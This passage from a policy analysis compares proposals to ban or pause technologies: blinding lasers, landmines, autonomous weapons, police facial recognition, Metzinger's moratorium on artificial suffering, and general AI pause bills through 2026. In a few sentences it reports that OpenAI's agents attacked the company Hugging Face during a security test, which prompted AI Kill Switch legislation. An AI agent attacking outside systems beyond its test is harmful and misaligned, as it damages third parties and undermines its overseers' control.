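Zhang and Dafoe also asked people to rate 13 problems that AI might cause. Respondents thought that violations of privacy and AI-assisted cyber attacks were among the most likely to affect large numbers of people within ten years. Bias in criminal justice and an AI accident that killed at least a tenth of humanity were among the least likely. But a year later San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition, partly because of the danger of racial bias. Campaigners took that danger to the city's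 supervisors without needing the public to rank it highly first.

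## Which features mattered: the cases compared

A narrow proposal could also fail to reach an official agenda. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create conscious machines or knowingly risks creating them. Most other AI research could have continued, yet no legislature or treaty body seems to have considered the idea.

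### A moratorium on artificial suffering

Metzinger feared that a conscious machine might suffer, and that such machines might one day far outnumber people. Nobody has a good theory of consciousness or suffering, so nobody can calculate the risk, and he argued that running an incalculable risk of this size is unethical. His proposed ban would last until 2050, though further research might justify ending it earlier or extending it.

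He had already taken the idea to officials, lecturing on it at the European Parliament in October 2017. The Parliament's technology assessment panel then published his chapter *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2018), which recommended that the European Union ban such research on its territory and seek international agreements. But the panel only advises the Parliament, and the European Commission's expert group on AI, to which he belonged, could not make laws either.

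In the same chapter, Metzinger recommended banning research into offensive autonomous weapons. In September 2018 the Parliament voted by a large majority to call for talks on a treaty banning such weapons, but it seems never to have voted on conscious machines. He also asked when it would be rational to give up research that might lead to self-improving systems "not reliably aligned with human values". This came close to the idea of a general halt, but Metzinger left the question open.

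According to *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024), politicians had several reasons to ignore machine consciousness. Experts disagree about whether a machine can be conscious, lawmakers know little about the subject, and other problems seem more urgent. Even Pause AI, a group that campaigns for a halt, put machine suffering last on its list of risks. Some critics also reject Metzinger's argument for a moratorium on "synthetic phenomenology", his term for machine consciousness. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) accuses him of a category error.

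The ban would also have been hard to apply. Regulators could easily identify a laboratory that announced it was building a conscious machine, but they had no test for whether other research risked creating one by accident. Metzinger proposed four conditions that he thought any suffering system must meet, including consciousness and an inner model of itself as the one who suffers. On his account, a machine that lacked any one of the four could not suffer. A rule requiring engineers to leave one out would resemble the fine-grained design rules Kurzweil wanted for nanotechnology, but nobody yet knows how to check whether a machine complies.

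### Seven proposals and six features

The entries in this table describe the period when people were debating each proposal. The last column gives the highest step each proposal reached on the ladder from public suggestion (1) to adoption (5), where 3 means it got onto the agenda of a body that can decide on it.

| Proposal | Victims or a familiar injury | Usable law | Close precedent | Low cost | Definable object | Established sponsor | Step |
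|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Landmines | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Autonomous weapons | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | 3 |
| Police facial recognition | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5, in some cities |
| Moratorium on artificial suffering | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | 1 |
| General halt before 2023 | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | 1 |
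| General pause or slowdown since 2023 | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | 3 |

Some of these entries are open to dispute:

- Blinding lasers had a close precedent because in 1980 the same treaty had banned weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, which armies hardly used.
- Landmines get "partly" for precedent because the bans on gas and blinding lasers concerned very different weapons.
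- They get "partly" for cost because many armies valued them, but the governments that gave them up had other weapons.
- Autonomous weapons get "no" for injury because people could only imagine the victims, as they could with general AI.
- They get "partly" for precedent because the laser ban was also a ban in advance, but on a much simpler device.
- They are on the third step because states have discussed them without agreeing to negotiate a ban.
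- Facial recognition gets "partly" for victims because San Francisco had figures about misidentified groups but did not yet know of a wrongful arrest.
- It gets "partly" for precedent because nearby Oakland already required its police to seek approval for surveillance tools, without banning any.
- The moratorium on artificial suffering gets "partly" for precedent because influenza researchers had once paused their riskiest experiments.
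- It gets "partly" for cost because few researchers were trying to build conscious machines, but Metzinger thought suffering might become profitable if it made machines learn faster.
- A general halt before 2023 gets "partly" for precedent because of the 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments.
- It gets "partly" for cost because stopping only the most capable systems would have affected a few laboratories, whereas stopping all AI would have been very expensive.

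### What a proposal needed to be discussed

States agreed to discuss autonomous weapons even though the weapons had no victims and no agreed definition, and states had much to lose by giving them up. This one case is enough to show that a proposal did not need victims, an agreed definition or small losses to be discussed.

Having existing law to build on mattered more in some places than in others. Diplomats needed it to raise autonomous weapons at the CCW, but since 2023 proposals for a general pause have reached legislatures without it.

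The sponsor column matches the outcomes best. Every proposal that reached an agenda had an established sponsor, and the two that stayed off had none. This match is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes partly from the ladder, whose second step is an established organisation taking up the proposal. It is not true by definition, however, since a single legislator can introduce a bill without any organisation behind it.

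No single feature was enough to get a proposal adopted, and even several together could fail. The proposed ban on autonomous weapons had usable law and an experienced sponsor behind it, but states have not adopted it. Sweden's proposals to ban blinding lasers failed repeatedly in the 1980s, although people already dreaded blindness and the law already forbade unnecessary suffering. States agreed to that ban only after the Cold War ended.

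Metzinger's proposal was narrow, but that was not enough to get it discussed. We cannot tell from this case what else the proposal needed, because it lacked victims, a basis in law, a clear definition and a sponsor. The proposal to ban autonomous weapons, which the European Parliament did take up, had both a basis in law and a sponsor.

### What a proposal needed to be adopted

How much a restraint required people to give up is more closely related to whether it was adopted than to whether it was discussed. Two of the three adopted restraints required giving up little and the third a moderate amount, whereas autonomous weapons reached an agenda even though restricting them would have meant giving up a lot. The "definable object" column matches adoption even more closely, with a clear "yes" for the three adopted restraints and for nothing else. The two features may work together, because people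 can more easily work out what they would lose if they know exactly what they are giving up.

Cases where the technology was the same but a ban required a larger or smaller sacrifice give better evidence of how much the sacrifice mattered. San Francisco banned facial recognition, which its police hardly used, while Detroit, whose police used it regularly, did not. New Orleans relaxed its ban and Finland left the landmine treaty after people there began to feel less safe, although the harm from each technology had not changed.

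A ban could also fail even when it required giving up little. In June 2020 members of Congress introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using facial recognition, and it never left committee. The technology and the harms were the same as in the cities that had passed bans, but a bill in Congress needs votes from members whose constituents have very different views about the police.

### The proposals since 2023

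In a March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked governments to impose a moratorium if AI companies did not pause voluntarily. No leading company paused in response, and no government imposed a moratorium. In October 2025 the Institute organised a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Its signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. In July 2026 employees of AI companies published their own open letter.

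Two months later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers could learn little about the dangers from models that weak. He had changed his mind because AI was now helping to build its successors, and because that July OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. He thought an extra year or two would give researchers time to greatly reduce the risk. But he wanted companies to keep training models, and to slow down only enough for safety work to keep up.

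He rejected a halt more bluntly in a second essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

President Trump refused even to slow AI development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States would keep its lead over China. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* adds that he has called the fear of AI taking over the world a "hoax". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes a hostile Chinese reaction from the state-run Global Times, which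 accused Amodei of trying to curb China's AI development.

The day after Trump's speech, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House a day later. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the terms. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. Until then, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

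Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, but it covers the most capable systems whatever their use, so it is a general halt in the sense used here. Both versions have bill numbers and are before committees, so by late 2026 a general halt was politically thinkable in the United States. This is a weak form of the third step, since members of Congress introduce thousands of bills and most never get a vote. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought this one unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The Democrats then won both chambers in November, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive the bill in January.

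### Which features had changed

The clearest change was in who was asking for a halt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had advised the White House against broad regulation in 2016, turned to policy work in 2023. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) set out its case for an international halt. Barnett and Scher conceded that there might not yet be a consensus for a halt, and that it would be difficult to implement and would delay AI's benefits. They therefore wanted governments to first build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal capacity to stop AI development if governments later decided to.

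Some employees of AI companies also publicly supported the Sanders bill. Cappelletti quotes an OpenAI researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, among others. Earlier advocates had feared that calling for a halt would alienate these companies. Not every safety group supported the bill, however. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the lawmakers but told Roll Call he preferred "a more measured approach".

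Supporters of a pause could now define, at least in part, what they wanted to stop. The bill's figure of 10²⁵ operations is the kind of threshold the AI Act already used. The bill's ban on superintelligence is much vaguer, and extends to systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans. A court that read this literally might find that models already on sale were illegal. Amodei would rather set limits by what a model can do than by how much computing power went into it, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposed no figures.

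Supporters could also point to an incident, the attack on Hugging Face. It hurt nobody, as Amodei acknowledged, so the table gives only "partly" for victims. But anyone could trace it to particular agents and to the company that ran them. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow down or shut off powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to customers and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it. The sponsors may well have been preparing the bill already, which would fit Kingdon's account of proposals waiting for a crisis.

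The legal position had changed much less. No treaty or older rule gave anyone an obvious basis for demanding a general halt, and nobody had yet halted a technology as widely used as AI. The economic cost of a halt had risen a great deal.

The losses a general halt would bring did not keep it off the agenda, so they were probably not the main obstacle to discussing one, but they may still be the main obstacle to adopting one. When Trump refused to slow down, he talked about what the United States would lose to China. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period before using a new model to improve later ones, while Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A company that waits alone may fall behind its rivals, so a rule for the whole industry would put each company at less of a disadvantage.

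Events since 2023 cannot show which of the changes got a pause onto the agenda, because sponsors appeared just as ChatGPT was making AI familiar to the public, and both may have been necessary. California's legislators considered a moratorium resolution in May 2023, more than three years before the attack on Hugging Face, so they did not need such an incident to take up the idea. In Congress, however, the bill to pause advanced AI came only after the attack.

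Local votes on data centres look more like the earlier narrow bans. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, cites a count of about 45 ballot measures in American communities in November 2026. About 33 restrictive measures passed. Voters were mainly concerned about electricity bills, noise and pressure on local infrastructure. A town that turns away a data centre may lose jobs and tax revenue, but its residents can still use AI that runs elsewhere. But if enough towns did the same, they might slow AI development overall without debating whether it was dangerous. National polling can't easily separate concern about data centres from concern about AI itself. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres, taken together, weighed heavily on their choice.

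### The European amendment of 2026

In 2026 the European Union amended its AI Act to delay some rules and add a ban. The Act imposes duties on companies whose systems it classifies as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. The amendment, which took effect in July, postponed these duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. It also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and AI-generated child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

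This fits the pattern in the table. The new bans protect people anyone can identify from the pictures, extend existing laws, and cost legitimate businesses very little. The duties on high-risk systems address harms that are harder to see, and many companies would have had to pay to comply.

But there are other explanations. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, so lawmakers could postpone the duties and still think the harms important. The bans also followed a scandal at the start of the year, when people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to make sexualised pictures of real women and some children. Without the scandal, the same victims and laws might not have been enough to produce the bans. The amendment is also only indirect evidence about a halt, because the high-risk duties would have regulated AI without stopping it, and lawmakers delayed rather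 than repealed them.

### Limits of the comparison

Seven cases are very few for comparing six features. Even if every entry were a simple yes or no, there would be 64 possible combinations, and the table contains at most seven. For example, it has no proposal with a strong sponsor and identifiable victims but no usable law, so it cannot show how far such a proposal would have got.

Hindsight also affects the entries. Blinding lasers get "yes" for low cost largely because the Pentagon gave them up and then said it had no military need for them. In August 1995, when the US Army was still ordering them, an observer could reasonably have entered "no". If the entries for cost depend on what governments later did, that helps explain why low cost seems to predict adoption.

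The proposals also influenced one another. Opponents of autonomous weapons cited the laser ban, and some had worked on the campaign against landmines. The Future of Life Institute organised a letter against autonomous weapons eight years before it asked for a general pause. A later proposal could therefore succeed partly because of an earlier one, so treating the seven as independent in a statistical comparison would overstate the evidence.

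The choice of cases probably also makes sponsors look more important than they were. People remember the landmine campaign because it succeeded and the autonomous weapons talks because they have lasted so long. Proposals that disappeared despite having a respected sponsor would be the best evidence against the importance of sponsors, but they are harder to find, and the seven cases include none.
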